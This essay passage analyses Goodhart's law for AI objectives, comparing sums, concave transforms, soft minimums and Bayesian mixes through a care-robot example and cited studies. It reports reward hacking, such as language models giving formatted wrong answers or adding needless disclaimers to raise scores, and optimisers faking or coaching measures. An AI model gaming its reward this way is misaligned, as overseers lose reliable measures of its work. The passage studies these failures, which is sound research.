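Another objection is that the proof relies on the robot being able to trade any feature for any other, limited only by resources. Real agents choose actions, and a single action usually changes many features at once. There are far fewer kinds of action than combinations of features. Many of the things people care about therefore rise and fall together in the situations an agent can easily reach, so it may be hard to raise the listed features without also raising the unlisted ones.

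Suppose the care system has 10 hours of a helper's time and can use them only to have the helper cook with the old man. Each hour adds 0.3 to comfort, 0.3 to company and 0.4 to independence. The system's proxy omits independence, but the system still reaches (3, 3, 4), one of the best states available. The theorem doesn't apply because it assumes that reducing independence would free resources for increasing comfort, which is false here.

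Now suppose the system discovers that the helper can cook for the man while chatting to him. An hour of this adds 0.5 to comfort, 0.5 to company and nothing to independence. Spending every hour this way raises the proxy from 3.46 to 4.47, so the system does that, and the man ends at (5, 5, 0). His independence was safe only because the system hadn't found a way to raise the other features without it.

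People who make the objection accept this. They claim that separating features takes capability, and that it takes more as the list grows. If the system also scored the man's appetite and mood, and both declined when he had nothing to do, it would have less reason to cook for him. This is a good argument for decomposition, because a longer list can protect features that aren't on it. At any level of capability, an incomplete proxy would work well enough within some margin of error. That margin shrinks as systems become more capable, so the outcome depends on whether people's ability to specify or teach their values improves faster than the systems' capability.

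Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give some formal support to the idea that capability matters. They study fixed objectives that score outcomes rather than actions. Under their conditions, virtually any such objective leads to catastrophe once the agent is capable enough, while simple or random behaviour is safe. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network, for example, will probably fall over, and would need training to do anything else, good or bad. They also prove that limiting capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. A designer relying on this result would need to know the right limit and keep the system within it.

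The optimiser need not be very capable, since leaving out features did harm even in Pan and colleagues' fairly simple simulations. Neth also gives a reason to expect correlations to break. The theorem's proof requires only that the proxy rise with the features it lists, so V need not depend on those features at all. If a designer lists one feature because it has usually accompanied another, the second is still unlisted, and the optimiser will reduce it whenever that frees resources for the first. The theorem therefore also covers mismeasured features, such as company measured by hours in the house.

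A more general objection is that the model assumes its conclusion. If both V and C rise with every feature, trade-offs are unavoidable by assumption, yet some improvements require no sacrifice elsewhere. Better sleep, for example, might make the man both more comfortable and more independent. This is a fair criticism of treating the theorem as a forecast. But a strong optimiser will make those improvements first, and after that it can raise the listed features further only by giving something up. The available actions may not let it drive independence all the way to its minimum, but it will accept any loss of independence in return for any gain in the features it scores.

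### What a finite list can protect

Armstrong often argues that, in many cases where others expect Goodhart's law to cause trouble, an AI unsure of people's values can safely optimise an average over the possibilities. But in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* he concedes that the problem will always remain if key variables are missing. If an AI's target mentions only world GDP and human survival, no function of those two will make happiness one of its goals. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that a system whose objective depends on only some of its variables will often set the others to extreme values.

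Armstrong's point holds without the theorem's assumptions about resources and trade-offs. If two plans have the same score on every listed feature, then F, the rule that combines the scores, gives them the same total, however much they differ otherwise. This is true whether F is a sum, a minimum, a soft minimum or any other rule. A designer can change F to protect a listed feature that the system is neglecting, but not to protect an unlisted one.

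A finite list of features need not lead to disaster. The list might be complete, and neither Armstrong nor the theorem rules this out, although nobody has a test that would confirm it. The loss from an incomplete list depends on what is missing. If each feature contributes the square root of the resources it receives, and there are 10 units to divide, leaving out one of three equally important features loses 18% of the greatest possible true value, while leaving out one of ten loses only 5%. These figures assume that more of one feature can make up for the lack of another. Armstrong distinguishes these features from necessary ones, such as the existence of conscious minds, without which nothing else has value. Leaving out a necessary feature could eliminate all value, however long the rest of the list is.

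Listing every feature that might matter guards against omissions, but useless features also lower true value. Armstrong's averaging approach roughly amounts to listing everything, since it gives some weight to every candidate. If the care system scored a fourth feature that did nothing for the man, it would divide its 10 units four ways and achieve a true value of 4.74, which is better than the 4.47 it achieves by omitting independence. With two useless features, true value would fall to 4.24, which is worse than the omission. Armstrong would rather have the AI add variables as its knowledge grows.

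Even a complete list of features can still lead to serious mistakes. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, extend the model to proxies that rise with every feature people care about but trade the features off differently than people do. The frontier is the set of states in which no feature can increase without another decreasing. If people value some state on the frontier very little, there is a proxy of this kind that leads the optimiser to it. Their example is an AI that runs a restaurant and has accurate data on both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. One possible proxy rises with both but is highest when the restaurant serves as many meals as it can and satisfaction is as low as possible.

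The same thing can happen to the old man. Suppose the system lists all three features but adds them up without the square roots, and gives comfort a weight of 1 and the others 0.9. It will put all 10 units into comfort, for a true value of 3.16, compared with 4.47 for the proxy that left out independence but kept the square roots. Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that such proxies exist, and that they haven't estimated how likely training is to produce one. In this example, though, a designer would produce one just by adding up the features in the most obvious way and getting the weights slightly wrong.

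## Diminishing returns on each feature

Taking the square root of each feature's score before combining them would have stopped the care system from putting everything into comfort, because each feature would then have had diminishing returns. This is the simplest answer to the claim that Goodhart's law only moves to each feature, among answers that change how the features are combined but not how they are measured.

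### Why a plain sum concentrates effort

Suppose the care system spends effort eᵢ on feature i, and each unit of effort raises that feature's score by rᵢ. Under a plain sum,

U = r₁e₁ + r₂e₂ + ... + rₙeₙ.

Another unit of effort on feature i always adds rᵢ, however much effort the system has already put into it. The system therefore does best by putting all its effort into the feature with the highest rate, even if that rate is only 1% above the next highest.

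Now let g be a concave function, meaning one whose slope falls as the score rises:

U = g(r₁e₁) + g(r₂e₂) + ... + g(rₙeₙ).

Another unit of effort on feature i now adds rᵢ times the slope of g at that feature's current score. As the score rises, the slope falls, and eventually the system gains more by working on another feature. Under the best plan, another unit of effort would add the same amount on every feature the system works on. If g is the square root, this happens when effort is proportional to the rates. A feature that is 1% easier to raise than two others then gets 33.6% of the effort, instead of all of it.

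To guarantee every feature a share, g has to be concave and also steep enough near zero that a neglected feature becomes worth improving. The square root and the logarithm both meet this condition because their slopes grow without limit as the score approaches zero.

### Armstrong's robot

Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, makes the same point about an AI that is unsure which reward is correct. A robot on a row of three squares can move one square or stay put each turn. One candidate reward gives 1 for each turn on the left square, and the other gives 1 for each turn on the right. The robot assigns the left reward a probability of 50.1% and the right reward 49.9%, and it can't learn anything more. It maximises a plain sum of the two rewards, weighted by these probabilities, so it goes left and stays there for ever.

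Armstrong argues that this isn't a mistake. Someone who cares only about turns on the right square, but doesn't know which reward the robot will find more probable, should still prefer a robot that picks a side, because switching back and forth wastes turns on the centre square.

Armstrong then makes the returns diminish. After n turns on a square, the next turn there gives a reward of 1/(log(n) + 1). With natural logarithms, the reward falls from 1 after one turn to 0.18 after a hundred and 0.07 after a million. He also adds a discount rate, so that later turns count for less. Without one there is no best policy, because maximizing reward would require spending infinitely many turns on the left and then infinitely many on the right.

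With both changes, the robot visits each square infinitely often, whatever the discount rate and however lopsided the probabilities, as long as neither probability is zero. If it stayed on the left, the value of staying longer would shrink towards zero while the value of crossing to the right stayed the same, so it would eventually have to cross.

But "infinitely often" promises less than it seems to. If we ignore discounting and the turns spent crossing, the robot balances the two squares when

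p_L / (log(n_L) + 1) = p_R / (log(n_R) + 1),

where p is the probability of each reward and n is the number of turns spent on its square. At 50.1% against 49.9%, a thousand turns on the right go with about 1,032 on the left, which is close to equal treatment. At 90% against 10%, ten turns on the right go with about three trillion on the left. If the payments fell as 1/√n instead, the ratio would be 81 to 1. Returns that diminish very slowly protect a feature only if its weight is already close to the others.

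### Four conditions for not fearing Goodhart effects

Armstrong concludes that people fear Goodhart effects partly because they know that their values aren't linear. A universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is not just as good as one with both. He lists four conditions under which we shouldn't "unduly fear" these effects:

1. The AI maximises a Bayesian mix, meaning an average of the candidate rewards weighted by their probabilities, instead of maximising only the most probable one.
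2. An ideal reward is among the candidates, and the AI doesn't penalise its probability.
3. The designers normalise the candidate rewards, which means putting them on comparable scales.
4. If the ideal reward has diminishing returns, the learning process explicitly includes them.

Armstrong thinks the hardest part is including the ideal reward without penalising it. Proxies are usually too simple, so a learning process that favours simple rewards will give the ideal one a lower probability than worse ones. If designers rely on a few simple proxies, the ideal reward may not be among the candidates. Diminishing returns can't fix that omission, just as no aggregation rule can protect an unlisted feature.

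Some rewards are much easier to raise than others, so without normalisation, an AI that considers many candidate rewards will put its effort into those that are easy to raise and not too improbable. Armstrong compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who overestimated the prize most. He says normalising removes this problem entirely, though every standard method adds small distortions of its own.

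*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment suggesting that the distortions can matter. It used judge models that score answers against several criteria. The gap between a judge's average scores for met and unmet criteria is wider for some criteria than for others, so criteria with equal weights have unequal influence. When the researchers used the correct labels to make these gaps equal, the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly by one judge's total score fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because dividing by a small gap magnifies the noise in that criterion's score. Capping how far any one criterion could separate two answers worked better than the other methods they compared. Such a cap resembles diminishing returns but is cruder, since any difference beyond it counts for nothing.

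In a comment, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah limits the whole argument to cases like Armstrong's, where the robot can't find out which reward is correct. Shah says, and Armstrong agrees, that fixing on the most likely or the average reward is almost always worse if an AI can gather information about what people want.

### The shape of the Pareto boundary

The harm from slightly wrong weights depends on which compromises are available. Armstrong describes this with the Pareto boundary, the frontier introduced earlier but with rewards in place of features. If the boundary is rounded, its middle gives every reward a good share, and a small error in the weights has a small effect. If it is flat, a small error can send the optimiser to one end.

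Suppose comfort and company can take any values that add up to 10, so the boundary of what is possible is a straight line. An optimiser that gives comfort a weight of 50.1% and company the rest chooses 10 units of comfort and no company. Reversing the weights makes it choose 10 units of company and no comfort. Now suppose that the squares of the two values must add up to 100, which makes the boundary a quarter circle. The same optimiser chooses about 7.09 units of comfort and 7.06 of company, and reversing the weights makes almost no difference.

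Diminishing returns can turn a flat boundary into a rounded one. If comfort and company must add up to 10 but each counts as its square root, the squares of the two contributions add up to 10, so the boundary is again a quarter circle. A commenter on the robot example expects real boundaries to have some rounded stretches and some that are flat or curve inward. The flat or inward-curving stretches make policies more extreme for some beliefs, but the rounded ones usually stop an optimiser from focusing on a single objective.

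Good compromises can also exist without diminishing returns. In another version of the example, Armstrong adds a square that gives 0.7 under the left reward and 0.5 under the right. If the left reward has a probability of 50.1% and the right 49.9%, the expected reward is about 0.60 per turn on this square and 0.50 on the left square, so the robot chooses the compromise even though both rewards are linear. If it maximised only the more probable reward, it would ignore this square.

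The opposite can happen when the rewards conflict. If the best square for the left reward gives 1.5 under that reward and −0.1 under the right one, the robot chooses it, and the right reward ends up lower than if the robot had done nothing. Armstrong expects this more often with opposed goals than with goals that only compete for resources. His example of opposed goals is keeping people happy and negative utilitarianism, which gives priority to reducing suffering. Most features of the old man's care only compete for the helper's time, but comfort and independence may sometimes be opposed, as when the helper takes over a task the old man could have done himself.

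### How fast returns diminish

To use diminishing returns, a designer has to choose how fast they diminish. A commenter objects that the exact rate may be very hard to infer, and that a wrong rate can cause slightly milder versions of the problems diminishing returns were supposed to prevent. Averaging over the possible rates doesn't obviously help, because slow rates will probably dominate the average.

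For example, suppose a designer thinks that the value of x units of company is equally likely to be x or √x. Between 100 and 10,000 units, the slope of √x falls by 90%, but the slope of the average of the two falls by only about 4%. x is so much larger than √x in this range that √x hardly affects the average.

Armstrong's reply is to renormalise the candidates so that the slow ones don't dominate. If the designer divides each candidate by its value at 10,000 units, the slope of the average falls by 75% over the same range. This is a large improvement, but the designer had to guess the range in advance. If the system later reaches a million units, the linear candidate is worth ten times as much as the other and dominates again. Strong optimisers are the most likely to go beyond the range the designer guessed.

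### Proxies that err on the safe side

A designer who can't work out how fast returns should diminish might choose a rate that is probably too fast. *The reverse Goodhart problem* gives some support for this. In one example, the proxy U is a concave function of the true value V, such as log V, scaled so that the two roughly agree in ordinary situations. As an optimiser pushes U up, V rises faster than U, so the outcome is better than the score suggests. Armstrong's more natural example is a system that maximises the welfare of the worst-off person when its designers care about total or average welfare.

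One commenter replies that maximising log V leads to the same actions as maximising V unless outcomes are uncertain. This is true when the logarithm is applied to V as a whole, but applying it to each feature separately changes what the system does. Here, one of the two possible errors would do much more harm than the other.

Suppose the care system has 10 units of effort, each of which adds 3 to comfort or 1 to either company or independence, and all the measures are accurate. If the true value is a plain sum but the proxy is a sum of logarithms, the system divides its effort equally and achieves a true value of 16.7 out of a possible 30. If the true value is a sum of logarithms but the proxy is a plain sum, the system puts all its effort into comfort, and the true value falls without limit as company and independence approach zero. The logarithmic proxy is overcautious in the first case,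 but with three features it can't lose more than two-thirds of the best possible total, because the most productive feature always gets a third of the effort.

Moving in the safe direction can still lower the plain sum, as it would if the system began by spending nearly everything on comfort and then moved to equal shares. Another commenter expects something similar from a system that gives 90% of its weight to the worst-off person and the rest to limiting its side effects. If the worst-off person got all the weight, average welfare would fall.

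Armstrong also has a more contentious construction, 2U − V, which rises even faster than U if V falls while an optimiser raises U. *All I know is Goodhart* illustrates this with a nail factory whose proxy, U, is the number of straight pieces of metal it makes. As the factory gains control of the world's metal, the proxy rises sharply and the number of real nails, V, collapses. A person who wanted twice the number of metal pieces minus the number of nails would be very pleased with this outcome.

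One commenter calls this "cheating for all practical purposes", because Armstrong builds the goal out of the proxy, which guarantees a link between them. Another compares it to drawing the bullseye after the shot. Armstrong replies that the relationship is symmetrical, since V is also twice U minus the new goal. Once U is fixed, anyone who can define one goal can define the other almost as easily. Neither complexity nor the use of a proxy can therefore explain why we expect Goodhart's law to hurt us. A third commenter thinks we expect this because people have seen many metrics diverge harmfully from their goals and none diverge helpfully.

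The charge of cheating seems fair against 2U − V, which nobody has a reason to want. It is weaker against concave feature scores, because a designer can choose them in advance and can assume that the value of company diminishes quickly without knowing the exact rate. But the safety argument compares a feature with a concave function of the same feature, so it doesn't apply if the measure tracks something else.

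### Experiments with language models

A plain sum of rewards can concentrate effort on some of them even when every measure is sound. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with equal rewards for a correct answer, the right format and a suitable length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to give short, correctly formatted wrong answers. Once these were common, it produced too few correct answers to learn from.

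Applying a concave function to each answer's score would not have solved this, because a score that can only be 0 or 1 has no intermediate values for the function to change. The diminishing returns have to apply to the average over many answers. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does roughly this by multiplying each reward's weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the reward's average as a share of its maximum. With γ at 0.75, a reward that has reached 90% of its maximum gets less than a quarter of the weight of one at 30%. In one comparison, the method averaged 26.6% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, against 22.8% with fixed weights, though its answers were also longer. The researchers warn that the method is sensitive to corrupted rewards, and that a reward far below its maximum may not have much room for real improvement. *Focal Reward* (2026) similarly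 shifts weight from satisfied rubric criteria to unmet ones, and reports average gains of 1.38 to 2.50 points over the best fixed weighting.

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*. They trained Gemma 2B, a small language model, on the sum of a helpfulness reward and a harmlessness reward. In the version they recommend, harmlessness above a threshold counts only logarithmically, and shortfalls below it count double. They also tested each of these changes separately. A larger model then compared each version's answers with those of a model trained on the plain sum. The figures show each changed version's win rate, excluding ties.

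| Change to the harmlessness reward | Wins on harmlessness | Wins on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm above the threshold, double penalty below | 75% | 52% |
| Logarithm only | 88% | 7% |
| Double penalty only | 65% | 60% |

The full change made answers less harmful without making them less helpful. Removing the logarithm lowered the average of the two win rates only from 63.5% to 62.5%, while removing the double penalty lowered it to 47.5%, largely because the model kept avoiding questions. The double penalty is also a form of diminishing returns, since a gain below the threshold counts for more than the same gain above it. This suggests that penalising very low scores matters more than discounting high ones. However, the model had only 2 billion parameters, and another model judged its answers.

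The experiment also offers some evidence about gaming. The model trained on the plain sum added disclaimers to raise its harmlessness score, including one saying it was not a doctor when asked about culture. The full change removed these disclaimers in the examples that Maura-Rivero and colleagues print. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) found a related effect. Training on a weighted sum of raw rewards pushed a model toward very high harmlessness scores, and the model then gamed the helpfulness reward more to keep its helpfulness score high too. Transforming the rewards before adding them reduced the gaming.

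### What a gamed feature can still take

In the earlier effort example, faking company earned 3 points per unit and honest work earned 1, so the care system spent all 10 units on faking when the scores were simply summed. If the system adds the square roots of the scores instead, it divides its effort in proportion to the rates of 1, 1 and 3.

| | Comfort | Independence | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
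| Effort | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Score | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| True level | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The true total is 4, compared with 0 under the plain sum and 10 if the system had worked honestly. The claim that decomposition leaves the loss as large as before is therefore false here, even though the company measure is no better.

The share of effort that goes to the faked feature depends on the curve. With square roots, if faking earned 100 points per unit instead of 3, it would take 98% of the effort. With logarithms, each feature gets a third of the effort however easy company is to fake, and the true total is 6.7. With a function that flattens even faster, such as −1/s for a score of s, company gets only 2.2 units and each of the others gets 3.9. Taking the minimum of the scores is the limiting case of such functions.

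The old man gets no company under any of these curves. Faking company raises the company score three times as fast as finding him real company, and it remains the faster way to raise any function that increases with that score. If the designer knew that faking could bring the score to 30, normalising each score by its highest possible value would stop company from taking more than its share, but faking would still be the quickest way to raise the company score.

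Concavity thus limits how much a gamed feature takes from the others, but it does not fix that feature's measure. It can even reduce the system's incentive to provide what the feature was meant to measure. With the company score already at 18, a small gain from an hour of real conversation would add only a third as much to the total as an equal gain in comfort, even though the man has some comfort and no company.

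## Taking the minimum or soft minimum of the features

A minimum is the limiting case of ever faster diminishing returns. With a minimum, the care system can improve its total only by raising its lowest score, so a very high score on company can't make up for a low score on independence.

### How the soft minimum works

The hard minimum of the feature scores x₁, ..., xₙ is simply the lowest of them. The soft minimum is

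softmin = −(1/b) log(exp(−bx₁) + ... + exp(−bxₙ)),

where log is the natural logarithm and b is a positive number that the designer chooses. Since exp(−bx) shrinks quickly as x rises, the lowest scores contribute most of the sum. The soft minimum never exceeds the lowest score and never falls more than (log n)/b below it. With three features and b = 10, the gap is at most 0.11, and it vanishes as b grows. As b shrinks towards zero, the rule comes to rank plans by their average score, just as a plain sum does.

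The soft minimum ranks the care plan that scored (9, 9, 2) above the one that scored (6, 6, 6) when b is below about 0.115, as a sum does. When b is higher, it ranks the (6, 6, 6) plan first, as a hard minimum does. A larger b also gives more weight to small changes in the weakest feature. In the (9, 9, 2) plan, that feature is independence, which has about half of the total weight when b is 0.1 and 99.8% when b is 1.

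The soft minimum is itself a form of diminishing returns. Its outer logarithm doesn't change the order of outcomes, so maximising the soft minimum is the same as maximising the sum of −exp(−bxᵢ) over the features, at least when the results of each plan are certain. Each term is concave, and at b = 1 its slope falls by 63% with each additional unit of the feature.

Both kinds of minimum need scores on a common scale. If the designer measures company in minutes instead of hours, its score rises sixtyfold, and it will probably stop being the lowest even though the man's life hasn't changed. A hard minimum also works badly when a measure breaks. If the company score sticks at zero, the minimum is zero whatever the system does, so the system has no reason to provide comfort or independence. A soft minimum would still rise a little if either improved.

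### The effort example under a minimum

In the effort example, the system has 10 units to spend, honest work on a feature earns 1 point per unit, and faking company earns 3. To maximise the lowest score, the system keeps all three scores equal. If s is the common score, comfort and independence take s units each and faking company takes s/3, so

s + s + s/3 = 10, and s = 4.29.

The true levels of comfort, independence and company are therefore 4.29, 4.29 and 0. The table compares them with the results of the other rules.

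| Rule | Company score | True comfort, independence, company | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 30 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Sum of square roots | 18 | 2, 2, 0 | 4 |
| Soft minimum, b = 0.1 | 13.7 | 2.72, 2.72, 0 | 5.43 |
| Soft minimum, b = 1 | 5.23 | 4.13, 4.13, 0 | 8.26 |
| Hard minimum | 4.29 | 4.29, 4.29, 0 | 8.57 |

Honest work would have produced 10, and the hard minimum loses only 14% of that. A soft minimum with b below about 0.037 does no better than the plain sum, because the system again spends every unit on faking.

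Under a hard minimum, the old man even gets more of the other features when company is easier to fake. If each unit of faking raised the company score by 100 points, the system would need to put only 0.05 units into it, and the true total would rise to 9.95. The danger comes from scores that are too hard to raise. If each unit of real company raised the score by only 0.01 points, the system would put 9.8 of its 10 units into company and leave the man with almost no comfort or independence.

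These totals assume that comfort can make up for missing company. If every feature is necessary, so that a life without company has no value, the outcome is worth 0 under the sum, the square roots and the minimum. This is a problem for the minimum, because designers are likely to choose it when they think every feature is necessary. The minimum does stop the system from neglecting a feature whose measure is sound, but once the system has gamed one measure, the minimum preserves much value only if the features can replace one another.

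### An over-cautious rule to begin with

*Reward splintering for AI design* considers an AI that has found several reward functions that all fit its training data but lead to different actions elsewhere. For example, an AI trained to make people happy may be unable to tell whether it was rewarded for smiles or for favourable survey answers. Armstrong urges caution because human value is fragile, which roughly means that an outcome can lose most of its worth by missing one component. He would therefore start the AI with what he calls an "over-conservative" rule, such as a smooth minimum of the candidate rewards. A plan that scores very badly on one candidate would then score badly overall.

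Armstrong intends the rule to be temporary. As the AI learns about people's preferences, it should learn directly that value is fragile and could then adopt caution that fits what it has learned. He adds in a footnote that a model of how cautious people are will probably underestimate how cautious the AI needs to be. He also wants the AI to ask people for more information, preferably about cases where the candidates disagree most.

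Armstrong takes the minimum of complete candidate rewards, whereas the effort example takes the minimum of one reward's features. The two approaches are similar when nobody knows which features matter. A commenter on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, a forum post about Armstrong's approach, argues that if what people want is best described as a smooth minimum of some of the features, but nobody knows which ones, then the best approximation is a smooth minimum of all of them with different weights. This argument supports the soft minimum only for someone who already thinks that human values have roughly that form.

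### Armstrong's case for a Bayesian mix

In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong argues against taking minimums as a general policy. He supposes that the AI knows every variable that might matter, but not which ones do. The variables fall into three groups. Some may be valuable, with value rising at a steady rate as they increase. Some may be necessary, like the conscious minds mentioned earlier, so that the valuable ones count for nothing without them. Others may be disastrous if they become negative, such as a measure that falls below zero when people suffer.

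A variable can belong to more than one group. For example, each increase in happiness might be worth the same in ordinary life, while falling below some critical level would be disastrous. Armstrong would then include happiness twice, once as itself and once as its distance above that level.

Let σ be one guess about which variables really count. The value of an outcome under that guess is

U_σ = (Σ v₁) · (Π H(v₂)) − Σ exp(−v₃),

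where v₁ runs over the valuable variables in the guess, v₂ over the necessary ones and v₃ over the potentially disastrous ones. H(x) is 1 if x is above zero and 0 otherwise, so losing one necessary variable wipes out the whole first part. (The original post ran the product over the wrong group, as a commenter noticed.) The Bayesian mix, U, is the probability-weighted average of U_σ. The conservative rule, μ, is the lowest U_σ.

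Suppose each group contains 100 candidates, of which only one really counts, and the AI has no idea which.

| What happens | Effect on the mix U | Effect on the minimum μ |
|---|---|---|
| A valuable variable rises by 1 | Rises by 0.01 | Rises only if that variable is the lowest in its group |
| One necessary variable is lost | The valuable part shrinks by 1% | The valuable part counts for nothing |
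| A potentially disastrous variable falls to −10 | Penalty of about 220 | Penalty of about 22,000 |

The mix is already cautious about disasters, because the exponential is so steep that even a 1% chance that it applies leaves a large penalty. The rules differ most over necessary variables. Armstrong imagines 10²⁴ candidates, only one of which is necessary. Under the minimum, losing any one of them counts as losing everything, even though each has a negligible chance of being the one that matters.

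The minimum does worst when something has already gone wrong. Suppose the valuable variables add up to 1,000 and all of them certainly count, but one of the 100 candidate necessary variables is already below zero. If this variable is the necessary one, the outcome is worth 0, so μ is 0 regardless of the total. An AI using the minimum would accept a plan that reduced the total to 0.001 in return for a one-in-a-billion chance of restoring the lost variable. An AI using the mix would refuse, because the mix values the present situation at 990. Since the starting total could be any size, there is no limit to how much value an AI using the minimum would give up for such a chance.

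Maximizing a soft minimum over the same 100 guesses is less extreme but still reckless. With b = 1, an agent doing this would not let the total fall to 0.001, but it would let the total fall from 1,000 to 20 for a one-in-50-million chance of restoring the lost variable. This is because the soft minimum hardly changes between a high value and a very high one while another guess gives 0.

Armstrong admits the comparison is a little unfair, since he designed the mix with care and then took a crude minimum of the same functions. A better minimum would use functions that included the likely trade-offs, but he thinks anyone who built those functions would be doing most of the work of building a good mix. More generally, he claims that any good reason for using a minimum or smooth minimum is also a way to improve the mix, though he says he hasn't fully proven this. If someone shows that the mix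 causes a problem, the designer can ask how bad the problem is and what people would give up to avoid it, and then put the answer into the mix.

This works well when the designer can name the problem. If the old man's family fears that the system will take away all his independence, the designer can include independence as a variable that may be necessary. It works less well for a problem that nobody has described, which is the usual motive for caution. Armstrong replies that we would still need a reason to expect the minimum to avoid the unknown problem. He allows that a crude minimum might be safer in practice than an elaborate mix with mistakes in it, because people may be too clever when they try to account for all their preferences.

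If the designer guesses that three of the 100 candidates are necessary when only two are, the weights in the mix change slightly and little harm follows. But if the designer leaves a necessary variable out of the necessary group, the AI may sacrifice it for a small gain and reduce the real value to zero.

*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* rejects the broader idea that uncertainty about the objective is enough to beat Goodhart's law. One worry in the discussion is that maximizing a mix of candidate objectives doesn't push an AI to satisfy all of them. If an AI thinks there is a 50% chance that the right objective is paperclips and a 50% chance that it is staples, it has no particular reason to make both. A defender of the mix replies that the AI would ask people before acting on a plan that scores very badly on some plausible candidate. The response is that asking has drawbacks, so at some point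 the AI will stop asking and may sacrifice one plausible candidate entirely for the others. Maximizing the minimum would avoid that sacrifice, but it would lead to the losses that Armstrong describes.

### Landmines and other adversaries

One commenter on Armstrong's argument objects that an adversary may have chosen the unknown variables. Suppose someone has to drive through an area where an enemy has laid a few landmines, and every route crosses some places where a mine could be. If the driver can predict where the mines are, even roughly, averaging over the possibilities gives the best route. But if the enemy is choosing places to catch the driver, the driver needs game theory and has to consider the worst way the enemy could distribute the mines. The commenter says this approach looks much more like using μ than U.

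In a small version of the problem, the enemy has one mine, the first road crosses one possible site, and the second crosses three. A driver who treats the four sites as equally likely always takes the first road and expects to meet the mine a quarter of the time. An enemy who knows this puts the mine on the first road, and the driver meets it every time. If the driver tosses a coin to choose the road, the risk is one half wherever the mine is.

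To arrive at the coin toss, the driver has to choose the strategy whose average result is best under the worst placement of mines. Armstrong's advice to put every good reason into the mix doesn't quite lead there. If the driver works out that a clever enemy is equally likely to mine either road, both roads carry the same risk. The average then gives no reason to prefer tossing a coin to always taking the first road, even though that makes the driver predictable. Taking the minimum for each outcome separately doesn't produce the coin toss either, because each road on its own has the same worst case.

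Even when nobody has deliberately put errors in a feature's measure, a strong optimiser tends to find them, as an adversary would. A designer who assumes that the errors will fall at random is therefore likely to be too optimistic. A participant in the discussion of *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* argues that worst-case reasoning doesn't require a real adversary. A guarantee that must hold in every possible case has the same form as a strategy that must succeed against every opponent. Such a guarantee requires accepting worse results on average, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the worst case is.

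### Vetoes that fail together

A minimum gives each feature something close to a veto, since one very low score is enough to rule out a plan. One participant in the same discussion says it is enough that whenever people would veto a plan, at least one model vetoes it too, even if none of the models matches what people want. The participant also suggests a milder version, in which the AI rejects any plan with at least a 5% chance of falling below some level of utility, but finds it inelegant because the percentage and the utility level are both arbitrary.

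This condition is much weaker than accuracy, and it explains why several flawed measures can be safer than one. A bad plan gets a high minimum score only if every measure rates it too highly. For example, a stranger in the next room scores well on the company measure but might score badly on a measure of loneliness.

If all the measures are imperfect, some plan can probably game them all, and the conditions that make one measure fail often make others fail too. Suppose ten measures each miss one bad plan in ten. If they miss plans independently, all ten will miss only one bad plan in ten billion, but if they always miss the same plans, taking the minimum of ten measures is no better than using one. Even when the misses are independent, a strong optimiser may find the rare bad plan that passes all ten, because it doesn't pick plans at random.

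The care system could have such a weakness if all three scores came from a questionnaire that the old man fills in every evening. Suppose each unit of effort spent coaching his answers adds 2 points to every score. Honest work can raise the lowest score only to 3.33, while coaching can raise all three to 20. The system would therefore spend all its effort on coaching, and the true total would be 0 under the hard minimum, just as under the plain sum. Coaching beats honest work under the minimum whenever it adds more than a third of a point to each score per unit of effort.

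The 8.57 in the effort example therefore holds only if faking company does not affect the other two scores. Designers who want to rely on vetoes gain more from measures with different sources of error than from adding more measures that share the same source. A thermometer reading, a count of conversations and an observer's record of what the man did for himself would be harder to fake together than three answers on one form.

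### Experiments with soft maximin agents

The most direct experiments on soft minimums are in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2022). "Maximin" means choosing the option whose lowest score is highest. The researchers trained simple agents in four small grid worlds, each with a primary objective that rewarded finishing the task quickly and an alignment objective that penalised side effects.

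In two of the worlds, the agent carried bottles to a destination and sometimes dropped one on the way. It could pick up a dropped bottle in one world, but in the other the bottle broke. In the Sokoban world, it had to push a box aside without trapping it in a corner. In Doors, it could walk around the doors in 10 moves, go through and leave them open in 6, or go through and close them in 8. The researchers judged the agents by a separate performance score that the agents never saw, which included penalties for bottles left on the ground, trapped boxes and open doors.

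The agents kept a separate estimate of future reward for each objective. Each rule transformed these estimates and added them up to choose an action. One rule, ELA, used 1 − exp(−x), which ranks actions exactly as the soft minimum with b = 1 does. Another, SFELLA, used the same function for negative values but log(x + 1) for positive ones, so that large gains still mattered. The main comparison was a threshold rule, which first brought the alignment objective up to a set level and then maximised the primary one. The table gives average performance over 5,000 rounds of training, repeated 100 times.

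| World | Soft minimum (ELA) | SFELLA | Plain sum | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 4.08 | 6.54 | 1.48 | 1.81 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 16.35 | 27.99 | 28.76 | 27.09 |
| Doors | −9.33 | 4.38 | −0.47 | 3.87 |
| Sokoban | 5.28 | −10.29 | −14.97 | 10.76 |

The true soft minimum beat the plain sum in two worlds and did much worse in the other two. SFELLA beat the threshold rule in three of the four, although the plain sum was slightly ahead of both in the world where dropped bottles didn't break. These results are for performance during learning. By the end of training, SFELLA and the threshold rule performed equally well in every world except Sokoban.

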